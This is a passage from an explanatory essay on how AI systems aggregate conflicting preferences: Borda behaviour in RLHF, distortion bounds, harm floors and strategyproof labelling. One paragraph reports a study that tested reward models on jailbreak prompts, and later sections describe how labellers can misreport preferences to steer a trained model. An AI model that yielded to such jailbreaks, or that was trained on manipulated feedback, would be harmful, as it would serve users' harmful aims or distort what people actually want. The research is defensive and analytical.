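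This view can't be turned into an objective that gives each outcome a number, because its comparisons run in a circle. Under this view, five lost limbs outweigh one death, and one death outweighs any number of lost fingers. But five lost limbs balance ten lost fingers, so eleven lost fingers outweigh five lost limbs. Numbers can't be ranked in a circle, so the system would need a separate rule for choosing among all three outcomes.

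Hart thinks the biggest problem for partial aggregation comes from Joe Horton, who showed that it gives odd answers when one combines groups. Suppose a hospital can treat only one ward in each pair:

| | First ward | Second ward | Treat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair 1 | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | Second |
| Pair 2 | 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | Second |

In the second pair, a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia, which balance only 400 lost fingers. The hospital then merges the first ward of each pair into one group and the second ward of each pair into another. It would be very strange for it to still treat the second group. Between just the dying patient and the thousand people who will lose fingers, it would save the dying patient. Yet it would abandon him after a hundred paraplegia patients were added to his side and five people who will lose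 limbs were added to the other, although his side gained more patients, with worse injuries. If the hospital treats the first group instead, it chooses to treat two wards together that it would have passed over separately.

Hart rejects the first result and accepts the second. He compares it to football, where a team can win by working well together even if each player is weaker than the opponent in the same position. The comparison makes the result less surprising, but a hospital's software would still give different answers, and patients could live or die, depending on whether a programmer had it handle the two pairs separately or plan for them together.

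Repeated risks cause a similar problem. Lazar (2018), in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, notes that in a single choice it may be permissible to prevent enough headaches rather than a very small risk of death, but making that choice often enough will eventually kill someone. A system that takes a one-in-a-million risk of death ten million times will cause about ten deaths on average. Horton argued that partial aggregation gives unacceptable answers in cases like this. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same problem arises even without risk, and attributes it to the principles Horton uses to connect choices made at different times.

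### Do the losses even out?

Repetition can also strengthen the case for the sum. Suppose the neighbourhood's 100 residents live on ten streets, ten to a street, and the system chooses option A every day, with the loss falling on a different street each time. Over ten days, each resident gains 2 points nine times and loses 12 once, for a net gain of 6. The same rotation with option B gives each of them only 4. Everyone does better with option A, which has the higher total, so the ten people who lose on a given day have a reason to accept it.

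This reply works only if the losses fall on different people over time. If the vans use the same street every day, the ten people who live there lose 120 points each over the ten days and their neighbours gain 20 each. The total is +600, the same as with the rotation. If changing the route lowers the total at all, the sum is highest when the vans always use the same street.

The ten people on the busy street already know they live there, and their evenings are no quieter if everybody had the same one-in-ten chance of ending up there before anyone knew where they would live.

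An AI system is especially likely to burden the same people repeatedly. A routing program given the same map and demand sends traffic down the same street every morning. A user with unusual tastes has them in every conversation with a chatbot. Whether such people gain overall depends on how their preferences compare with everyone else's across many questions, and researchers can measure this.

### An experiment on who loses

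Wojtowicz and colleagues did this with choices made by real people in four settings. In the kidney data, each person made about 400 choices between two patients, who were described by five features such as years of life gained and years of waiting. In the food data, 19 people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue each made 45 choices about who should receive a donation. The third dataset came from Moral Machine, an online survey of trolley problems, and included people who had answered between 100 and 500 questions. The fourth, Community Alignment, contains over 200,000 comparisons of language-model answers by more than 3,000 people in five countries. The researchers kept the 2,387 people who had made at least 20 comparisons.

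For each person, they estimated how much each feature mattered, then calculated how well that person would fare if one model answered all the questions in the dataset. A score of 0 means the person does as well as if the model picked between the two options at random. For example, if Ann likes one answer 2 points more than the other and the model gives it 80% of the time, she scores 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6 on that question. If the model gives it only 30% of the time, she scores −0.4. Her welfare is her average over all the questions, so gains on some questions can offset losses on others. A negative average means the model is worse for her overall than picking at random.

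The researchers compared four ways of combining preferences. The utilitarian optimum maximises the weighted sum. Pooled RLHF fits one model to everyone's choices without tracking who made them. Random dictatorship lets one person, picked at random, decide. Harm-bounded alignment maximises the sum but doesn't let anybody's welfare fall below a chosen floor.

On the language-model data, the first three methods all left some annotators with negative welfare, meaning their losses outweighed their gains. The researchers plotted the spread of welfare but didn't say how many annotators ended up below zero. Welfare also varied widely, and the gap between the best-off and worst-off widened when the researchers assumed people chose more consistently. Harm-bounded alignment kept everyone above the floor.

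The researchers also measured how much total welfare random dictatorship gives up compared with the utilitarian optimum:

| Dataset | Average majority margin | Welfare lost | Accuracy in predicting each person's other choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language-model answers | 60 points | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% | 79.5% |
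| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people who prefer each option, so 60 points means a split of 80% to 20%. Random dictatorship loses less when people agree more. It also spreads welfare most evenly when people choose very consistently, which partly makes up for the lower total.

Random dictatorship can be much worse for a minority than the sum is. Suppose 90 people prefer one answer by 0.1 points each and ten people prefer the other by 2 points each. The sum always picks the ten's answer, because 20 is more than 9, but random dictatorship picks it only one time in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the share of welfare lost this way can get arbitrarily close to 100%, or even exceed it, though this extreme pattern didn't arise in their data. The sum protects a minority only when its total losses exceed the majority's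 total gains, so it can still fail a few people who each lose a lot.

The last column is a reason to be cautious about individual results. For trolley problems, the estimated preferences predicted people's other choices only 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors in these estimates largely cancel in the average but not in any one person's score, so they can make people look worse off than they are. The language-model estimates were better, but they also came from only about 57 comparisons per person, so some of the annotators with negative welfare may be doing fine.

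The results depend less on the shape of people's utility functions. The researchers added squared terms, so that each extra year of life could matter more or less than the one before. If utilities have that shape, deploying a model that ignores it would lose between 0.9% and 4.0% of total welfare. On the kidney data, where the more complex functions predicted choices better, the same people came out best off and the same people worst off with either kind of function.

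### Floors under people's losses

With a harm floor, the system maximises the sum without letting person i's utility fall below some level bi. The delivery example shows how much such a floor lowers the sum. Suppose the ten people live permanently on the busy street, the system can use different plans on different days, and the floor caps each person's average daily loss.

| Largest average loss allowed | Best schedule | Average change in total | Weight on each of the ten |
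| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | A every day | +60 | 1 |
| 8 | A on 3 days in 7, B on the other 4 | +48.6 | 1.29 |
| 5 | B every day | +40 | 1.29 to 1.8 |
| 2.5 | B every other day, C in between | +20 | 1.8 |
| 0 | C every day | 0 | 1.8 or more |

The last column illustrates a theorem of Wojtowicz and colleagues. They prove that the best outcome with floors also maximises an ordinary weighted sum, in which person i's weight is wi + ηi. The extra weight ηi can be positive only if that person is exactly at their floor. Raising the floor slightly lowers the total by ηi for each point. In the second row, each of the ten has an extra weight of about 0.29, so lowering the limit on each person's loss by one point reduces the total by about 2.9 points. Once the limit is below 5, the reduction is 8 points. They also prove that the reduction per point never gets smaller as the floors get tighter.

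An engineer can't always replace a floor with a choice of weights, although this makes the two look equivalent. At the weight in the second row, A, B and every mixture of the two tie, so the floor, not the weights, determines the compromise of using A on three days in seven.

On the language-model data, mean welfare fell as Wojtowicz and colleagues tightened the floor. They report that the drop came from a few annotators who would otherwise have fallen below the floor, though they show the size of the drop only in charts. The pattern was similar when they capped each person's loss at 5% of the most that person could gain. If one of these annotators left the dataset, everybody else did better.

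Protecting a few people from loss can take away much of the benefit to everyone else. Suppose a model faces only one question, and 2,386 annotators prefer the first answer while one prefers the second. A floor of 0 forces the model to toss a coin, because anything better for the majority is worse than a coin toss for the dissenter. With more questions, the model can side with the dissenter where the others care less, but a person who disagrees with them about nearly everything still has something close to a veto. As in Blue's case, many people give up a benefit so that one person doesn't lose. A lower floor weakens the veto but allows more harm.

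Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a constraint based on "public spirit", which lets a person's loss grow with the benefit to society. If γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures public spirit, a plan is allowed only if every person who loses satisfies

(1 − γ) × own loss ≤ γ × average gain

where the average covers everyone, including the losers. At γ = 0.6, people accept a loss of up to 1.5 times the average gain. Option A has an average gain of 0.6 and costs each of the ten 12 points, so they would accept it only if γ were at least 0.95.

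This rule uses the average gain instead of the total, so small gains don't add up as the number of winners grows. If one resident loses 20 points and everyone else gains a hundredth of a point, the average gain never exceeds a hundredth, even with a billion winners. The rule blocks the plan unless people care at least 2,000 times as much about the average gain as about their own loss. Larger benefits can still justify a serious loss. At γ = 0.6, a plan that kills one person and saves a thousand passes in a village of 1,001 people, where the average gain is almost one life. In a country of a million, the same plan fails because the 998,999 people it doesn't affect bring the average gain down to about a thousandth of a life.

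## What pooled human comparisons measure instead of the sum

Wojtowicz and colleagues could work out who gained and who lost because their data recorded which person made each choice. Developers who use RLHF usually drop that information and fit one reward model to the pooled choices. The fitted reward would recover people's tastes if everyone had the same ones, but when people want different things, it follows an old voting rule, which can rank answers quite differently from the sum of their interests.

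### From choices to Borda scores

The usual reward model assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. This gives every answer a reward r, and the probability that a person prefers answer x to answer y is

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns a gap in reward into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards until the choices people made are as probable as possible.

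Suppose the delivery system shows residents two plans at a time, and everyone always picks the one they prefer. The 90 neighbours rank the plans A, B, C, and the ten people on the busy street rank them C, B, A. So 90% of choices favour A over B, and the same share favour B over C and A over C. No set of rewards fits all three figures, because reward gaps that give 90% for the first two would give almost 99% for the third. The best fit puts A at about 1.63, B at 0 and C at −1.63, and predicts that A beats B 84% of the time and C 96% of the time.

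Both predictions are wrong, but their average is 90%, which is right. This is true in general if training can give each answer any reward at all, independently of the others. At the best fit, a small change in r(x) can't improve matters, so the derivative is zero, which means that

chance that x beats a randomly drawn alternative = average of σ(r(x) − r(z)) over the alternatives z

The left side is the Borda score of x, which comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the eighteenth century. The right side rises whenever r(x) rises, so the answer with the higher Borda score always has the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo, who assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true, but the ranking result doesn't need that assumption.

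The three delivery plans have Borda scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so A comes first, as it does under the equal-weight sum. Now suppose the ten residents lose 120 points each under plan A instead of 12. A's total falls from +60 to −1,020, while B's stays at +40. But every resident still ranks the plans in the same order, so the recorded choices and the fitted reward stay the same, and collecting more error-free choices wouldn't reveal the larger losses.

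Borda scores also depend on which answers people get to compare. Suppose 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the pairs are drawn evenly, A beats a random alternative 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so B scores 70% and gets a higher reward than A, although most users prefer A. If C makes up less than a fifth of the answers drawn, A gets the highest score.

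This is a problem for language models because they tend to produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Extra paraphrases of C can put B ahead of A even if what people want hasn't changed. Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits the same model to users' votes between chatbots, because it shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

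Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that this rewards blandness, because an answer that some people love and others hate loses many of its comparisons. They also note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. This vote also discards the difference between a 90% majority and a 51% one.

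### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the Borda result to RLHF. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who they are, what day it is, or which instructions they were following.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of them lose 1 point when an answer mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 points, but 80% of the choices go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. (Here even the customers' own average points the other way, before one asks whether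 the customers are the right people to consult.)

People's utilities for an answer vary randomly around that answer's average. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that pooled choices rank answers by average utility if this variation is independent from one answer to the next and follows the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer. The grant does not meet this condition because opinions about it are much more lopsided than opinions about a tip on essay length.

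They prove that without some condition of this kind, any procedure that learns only from pooled comparisons will rank average utilities wrongly for some population, even with unlimited, error-free data. The fitted reward can also get the order wrong even when, in every pair, most people prefer the answer with the higher average utility.

Another of their results shows how close the Borda rule is to a weighted sum. An answer's Borda score is the average, over people, of its percentile in each person's own ranking. So pooled comparisons add up something like utilities, but on a scale that rises in equal steps from each person's least favourite answer to their favourite. This scale comes with the data, so nobody has to choose it. In the delivery example, each neighbour contributes 1, 0.5 and 0 for plans A, B and C, and each of the ten contributes 0, 0.5 and 1. This is close to range normalisation,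 and it also hides how much the ten have at stake.

The paper also measured hidden context in real training data. Anthropic had published a dataset in which some people chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested them with "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%.

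To address this, they learned a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that disagreement in the data produces a wide distribution. Judging answers by the low end of the distribution cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the better version, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. These were small experiments with 2023 models. This cautious rule also isn't designed to recover the sum, and it would probably count against mentioning the Pell Grant, since people disagree about that too.

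### What people's mistakes reveal

Error-free choices don't show how strongly people feel, but real people make mistakes, and they make fewer when more is at stake. Suppose each resident follows their own Bradley–Terry model and picks A over B with probability σ(η × gap), where the gap is how many points better A is for that resident and η measures how closely choices follow utilities. A neighbour's gap is 1. Each of the ten has a gap of −7 if they lose 12 points under A, or −115 if they lose 120.

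| η per point | Choices for A over B if the ten lose 12 | If the ten lose 120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 50.6% | 47.2% |
| 1 | 65.8% | 65.8% |

With η at 0.1, the residents choose so erratically that a majority picks whichever plan has the higher total. It takes tens of thousands of choices to detect this, because 50.6% is so close to an even split. With η at 1, the two cases differ by less than one choice in ten thousand, and A wins in both.

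The probability of choosing A is σ of the gap, and σ is close to a straight line only near zero. If it were straight everywhere, the average of people's choices would always reveal the average of their gaps. But once one of the ten is almost certain to choose B, a larger loss can't make them much more certain.

Gölz and colleagues used this to prove that some loss is unavoidable. They set each person's utilities between 0 and 1, which also fixes the scale for η. Suppose η is 5 and there are many possible answers. About 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so the special answer wins exactly half its comparisons overall. The other answers tie with each other, so every pair splits evenly. If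 each person makes only one comparison, no amount of data can identify the special answer, although its average utility is 0.20 and every other answer averages 0.08.

### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz and colleagues call the ratio in that example (about 2.5) distortion. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any system could achieve divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always achieves the highest possible average utility.

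Their bounds rest on several assumptions. Every person follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same η, though their utilities can differ in any way. The people making comparisons are a random sample of the users. There is one prompt, the number of comparisons is unlimited, and the reward model can give any answer any score. The first set of results also assumes no penalty for drifting from the base model, so RLHF picks the answer with the highest Borda score.

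Under these assumptions, RLHF's distortion is at least about η and, for large η, at most about η²/4. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, has lower distortion. It uses no reward model and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. If one answer beats all the others, it always gives that answer. If there are three answers, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A by equal margins, it gives each a third of the time.

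The proof for Nash learning is short. Let ℓ be the average slope of σ(ηt)/η as t goes from 0 to 1, and note that its slope at 0 is 1/4. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the chance of choosing the answer worth u over the answer worth v satisfies

σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η(u/4 − ℓv)

Now average over everyone, with u from the Nash mixture and v from the best possible one. The Nash mixture wins at least half the time, so the left side can't be negative. Its average utility is therefore at least 4ℓ times the best one, which gives a distortion of at most

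(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η))

For large η this is about η/2. The hidden special answer shows that no method can guarantee less when each person makes one comparison. A Borda score compares two answers only through their results against the others, so the proof for RLHF has to use the inequality twice, which squares the bound.

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst case for Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
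| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

So the guarantee gets weaker as people get better at choosing what they want. Nash learning has the same problem in the delivery example. If residents make no mistakes, plan A beats both other plans with 90% of the choices, so Nash learning picks A even if the ten lose 120 points each.

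A ratio also depends on where zero is set. In the original delivery example, a system that picked C would forgo 60 points. If the totals include the residents' starting level of 20, the ratio is 2,060/2,000, or 1.03. If they include only gains over the present, the ratio is infinite, because C adds nothing. The bounds are most useful when a score of 0 means that an answer is worth nothing to anyone.

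### Staying close to the base model

In practice, RLHF penalises drifting from the base model. Gölz and colleagues prove that this penalty can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with η, while Nash learning keeps the same bound as without the penalty.

Their example has three answers, a, b and c. Almost all the comparisons include c, but the base model hardly ever produces c, and the penalty keeps c rare. RLHF can therefore only shift probability between a and b, whose rewards depend on how often each beats c. Suppose η is 10, and nearly everyone values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1. Two people in 10,000 instead value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but those two people always choose b over c, which gives b slightly more wins than a. So RLHF shifts probability towards b, although the average utility of a is 500 times as high.

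Gölz and colleagues left open what happens if the comparison data and the base model contain the same answers in the same proportions. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) takes up that question (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers). It studies a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, and concludes that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between those proportions. In a representative case, the distortion is about η × B, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its frequency in the base model. For example, if some answer is 100 times as common in the data as in the base model, B is at least 4.6. With no mismatch, RLHF matches the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

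The paper's subtitle calls RLHF a "decent utilitarian aligner", and its summary for general readers says that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down. I think this is fair as a comparison with other methods that use the same data. Developers can also act on the paper's findings by collecting comparisons between answers from the model they are about to train. But the best possible rate still grows with η. At η = 10, the best possible guarantee from one comparison per person is a fifth of the achievable average.

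### An average that hides a group

All these bounds concern the average over the whole population. Suppose 90% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other 10% value A at 0 and B at 1. Giving everyone A yields an average of 0.9, the highest any single answer can achieve. The distortion is therefore 1, the best possible value, even though 10% of users get an answer they value at 0.

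In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues showed how to extend the Nash guarantee to groups. Their method trains one system that is given each user's group memberships and can adapt its answers to them. For every group on a list fixed in advance, the system achieves the same bound that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. The method still needs only one comparison per user.

The method keeps a mixture of answers for each group, combines the mixtures of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's comparison. Training a separate system for each group wouldn't work because groups can overlap. A user might be both a beginner and a Spanish speaker, and with many groups, each combination would have too few people to learn from.

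They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and holding back other ratings to measure welfare. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This means the group got about 93% of the welfare that the best single mixture could have given it, rather than 78%.

If the members of a group share a favourite answer and the system can give it, the distortion approaches 1. If membership is unrelated to what people like, no method can beat the general bound. The ten people on the busy street would be a useful group to put on the list, but the method would help them only if the system could give them a different plan from their neighbours, which it can't do because vans can't use a street for some residents and avoid it for others.

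### When everyone agrees and the reward doesn't

So far, we have assumed that the reward model can give every answer any score. Such a model at least respects unanimity, because an answer that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda score. Real reward models have to score answers they have never seen, so they compute the score from an answer's features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that if the score is a weighted sum of these features, the Bradley–Terry fit can rank one answer above another even though everyone prefers the second. The same is true of a broad family of similar training objectives.

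*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example that shows why. Suppose a delivery plan has two features, speed and quiet, and the only resident cares ten times as much about quiet as about speed. Plan P is 1 unit faster than plan Q and equally quiet. Plan R is 0.01 units slower than Q and 0.01 units quieter. The resident ranks them P, R, Q.

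Now suppose the squares of the reward's two weights must sum to 1, so the weights can't both be large. Two of the three comparisons, P against Q and P against R, depend almost entirely on speed. The third, Q against R, involves such small differences that getting it right barely improves the fit. So the best fit puts nearly all the weight on speed and ranks Q above R, even though the only person involved prefers R.

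That limit can arise without anyone imposing it. When people disagree about a pair of plans, any large gap in reward between them fits somebody's choice badly, so disagreement keeps the weights small. The limited weight then goes mostly to differences that are large or common in the data, and a small difference can get too little weight even if everyone agrees about it.

This failure is more basic than the loss of intensity. If everyone prefers R to Q, any weighted sum of their utilities with positive weights ranks R above Q, so a reward that ranks Q above R isn't such a sum.

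Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and a limit on its weights. Their polynomial example needs only three voters, though the number of answers grows with the degree. These are carefully built examples, and the proofs don't establish how often such failures happen in real training.

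They also show that a linear reward respects unanimity, under suitable conditions, if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space equally and the answers in each pair are always equally far apart. Ge and colleagues change the rule instead of the data, allowing only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, their rule chooses a ranking whose top answer wins the most majority votes against other answers, then applies the same test to second place, and so on. This restores unanimity, but a loss of 12 and a loss of 120 still count the same in a majority vote.

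### Asking each person for more

In the example with the special answer, a second comparison from each person would help. Someone who picks the special answer once has about a 40% chance of belonging to the minority, twice the usual 20%, so they are more likely than not to pick it again. If people's mistakes are independent, they choose the special answer both times in 31% of cases, while an ordinary answer wins twice in 25%. Gölz and colleagues point out that a sophisticated enough rule could use such patterns. RLHF and Nash learning can't use them. If the example is changed slightly so that the special answer loses narrowly to every other one, both methods avoid it however many comparisons each person makes.

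Two comparisons per person can't distinguish an answer that 20% of people love and 80% mildly dislike from one that 20% hate and 80% mildly like, because both produce exactly the same pairs of choices. Three comparisons can, because the first answer wins all three in about 24% of cases and the second in about 19%. With dozens of comparisons per person, one can estimate each person's utilities directly, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did. But somebody then has to decide whether Ann's consistent choices mean she cares more than Ben or is more careful.

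People tend to decide faster when they like one option much more than the other, so a short response time may indicate a strong preference. But it may also mean that the person reads quickly or is bored.

Another approach is to ask people for numerical ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on people's utilities recovers the average, whatever the hidden context. This works only if Ann's 7 means the same as Ben's 7 and both report their ratings honestly.

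Aouad and colleagues keep the single comparison per person and change how the reward model learns from it. They first show a flaw in the usual method, assuming that utilities are linear in an answer's features and that the differences between answers follow a bell curve. Under these assumptions, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of people's utilities, in which each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing the first answer in a pair. Someone who chooses almost at random has a weight of about 0.25, while someone who is 99% sure every time has a weight of about 0.01, so the people who care or know most count about 25 times less than those who choose almost at random.

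The "sign estimator" counts only how many choices the reward model predicts wrongly, regardless of the model's confidence. In effect, it aims to match the majority's choice on each pair. It provably ranks answers by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric, so that for everyone who likes an answer 3 points more than average, somebody else likes it 3 points less. In tests on simulated personas based on real users, without requiring symmetry, the learned reward disagreed with the population's true preferences on 8% of pairs, down from 12% with the usual method. The angle between the learned and true directions fell from 63 to 41 degrees.

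Symmetry is a reasonable assumption for many matters of taste, but it excludes cases where a few people have much more to lose than the rest. In Aouad and colleagues' example against RLHF, 70% of people gain 1 point from an option and 30% lose a large amount. If the loss is 10 points, the average change is −2.3 points, but 51% of choices still favour the option. The sign estimator would also favour it.

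## Exaggerated reports and rules meant to keep people honest

Asking people how much they would gain or lose gives a system information that single choices leave out, but it also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In the delivery example, a finer scale for the ten people on the busy street changed the result, and they can get the same effect by exaggerating. If all ten report 1.5 times their real losses, option B wins. If they report double, the system leaves the vans alone, which is what they wanted most.

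Their 90 neighbours can exaggerate too. If everyone doubles their report, A leads again by 120 to 80, and the ten have to exaggerate more to change the result.

A cap on reports stops the exaggeration from escalating but doesn't make the reports accurate. Suppose people can report a change of at most 20 points either way. The neighbours each claim to gain 20 under A and nothing under B, and the ten each claim to lose 20 under both. A's total is now 1,800 − 200 = +1,600. Once everybody reports the maximum, the sum depends only on how many people are on each side, so A's total would be the same if each of the ten really lost 20 points under A. In that case, the plan would leave the neighbourhood worse off than no change (180 − 200 = −20).

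### Do people really do this?

In 2016, the Washington Post reported that a man in Maryland, annoyed that the navigation app Waze was sending drivers down his street, posted false reports of wrecks and speed traps there every rush hour. Waze blocked him after about two weeks.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), in which 750 people used a music player built for the study. Some participants read that the player learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it learned mainly from how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second only 6.4, although the algorithm was the same. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also used the like and dislike buttons more than people who didn't. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did similar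 things on real platforms, such as ignoring a song they liked so that they wouldn't get too many similar ones.

These listeners were mostly helping the player learn their own tastes, though, and nobody else lost anything. Those who expected recommendations also didn't respond more strongly to what they had read about the algorithm, though they might have if they had been steering it carefully. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites two examples with more at stake. Weather forecasters sometimes overstate the chance of rain, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, sometimes lie about themselves to qualify for better-paid work.

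None of these studies measures how often people who compare chatbot answers misreport their preferences to steer the model. That would be hard to measure because, as Cen and colleagues point out, a platform can't easily tell a "like" that reflects someone's taste from one meant to influence what comes next.

### Means, medians and an impossibility theorem

Some rules give people no reason to exaggerate. Suppose five residents decide how many vans an hour may use their street, and their ideal numbers are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Both the mean and the median are 30. Ann, who wants 40, can report 90 instead. That raises the mean to 40, but the median stays at 30. If she reports a number below 30, the median moves further from 40.

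The median is strategyproof here because each person likes a number less the further it is from their ideal, in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Hao and Duan trace the result to the economist Hervé Moulin, and note that even a group can't all gain by lying together. If everyone also loses one point for each van above or below their ideal, the median has the highest total, so using it to keep people honest doesn't lower the total. But if the resident who wants 10 vans loses ten points for each extra one, the highest total is at 10 vans, while the median is still 30.

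In most decisions, the options don't fall along a line like this. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no voting rule solves the problem in general. Suppose a rule always picks a single winner, at least three options can win, and people may rank the options in any order. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, which means it always picks one particular person's favourite.

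The Borda scoring example from the last section shows the kind of lie that is unavoidable under the theorem. There, 60% of users ranked three answers A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A, so the fitted reward put B first. If the 60% still report A as their favourite but falsely choose C over B whenever they compare the two, B's score drops from 70% to 40%, and A wins with 60%.

Gibbard proved in 1977 that even a rule that uses chance can be strategyproof only if it is a lottery over very simple rules. In each of these simple rules, either one person's report determines the outcome or the choice is always between the same two options. If the overall rule must also pick any option that everyone ranks first, it has to be a random dictatorship, where the system draws one person at random and gives them their favourite.

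### One liar among a hundred

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to RLHF. Each of k labellers compares the same number of pairs of answers, and each labeller's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of its features. A dishonest labeller chooses as if they had different weights. The system tries to maximise the labellers' average utility.

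A labeller can gain without exaggerating what they care about, by lying about something they don't care about. Suppose Ann cares only about how short an answer is, and Ben only about how friendly it is. One answer has half a unit of each quality, and another has three quarters of a unit of shortness and no friendliness. With honest reports, the first answer wins with a total score of 1 against 0.75, and Ann gets 0.5. If she claims to dislike friendliness as much as she likes shortness, the first answer's total falls to 0.5, the second wins, and she gets 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can also defeat a rule meant to protect the worst-off labeller.

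Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeller can make the learned policy (the way the finished system behaves) almost arbitrarily bad. They use an example like this one. Plan P gives 99 residents 0.1 points each and gives Ann nothing. Plan Q gives Ann 0.1 points, gives the others nothing, and paints the vans green, which nobody cares about. If Ann says that green vans are worth 10 points to her, Q gets a reported total of 10 and beats P, which has 9.9. The true total falls from 9.9 to 0.1. Ann lies about the colour instead of exaggerating the feature she really cares about because Q has very little of that feature, and the system limits how much weight she can put on any one feature.

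The example works only because Ann can claim a preference about a hundred times as strong as anyone else's. Rescaling everyone's reports to the same size would stop her here, but it would also hide real differences in what people have at stake.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. Suppose 100 residents are choosing a site for a parcel locker. Each gives the spot outside their own door a 1, the corner shop 0.99, and every other site almost nothing. The corner shop's total is 99. If the rule lets one resident decide, whether or not that resident is picked at random, the locker goes outside that resident's door, for a total of about 1. A rule that only ever considers the same two sites doesn't help either, because there are many possible sites and any of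 them could be the popular one.

In this example, a plain sum with reports capped at 1 would pick the corner shop, and no single resident could change that by lying. Yet requiring a rule that nobody can manipulate under any set of preferences loses almost all the welfare here.

### A median for chatbots

To get around their own theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the kind of choice the system faces. Their algorithm estimates each labeller's feature weights from that person's comparisons, then takes the median weight on each feature separately. Since the estimates are uncertain, it considers every set of median weights that fits the data and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across that set.

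The algorithm relies on the strong assumption that the system can set each feature anywhere within fixed limits, independently of the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if that weight is negative. A labeller who likes friendly answers can change the result only by claiming to dislike them, which turns friendliness down.

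If the algorithm knew everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty would always be the best policy for each labeller. Because it has to estimate them, a labeller might still gain a little by lying, but no more than about

κ × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ is larger when those comparisons tell the system less about the policies it could choose. With 100 times as many comparisons, the most anyone could gain is ten times smaller.

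The guarantee on welfare is harder to use. With k labellers, d features and n comparisons from each labeller, average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. The second term grows with the number of labellers, and with 100 labellers and ten features, reducing it to 0.1 takes ten million comparisons from each person. The algorithm may do much better in practice, since the formula gives only an upper limit on the shortfall.

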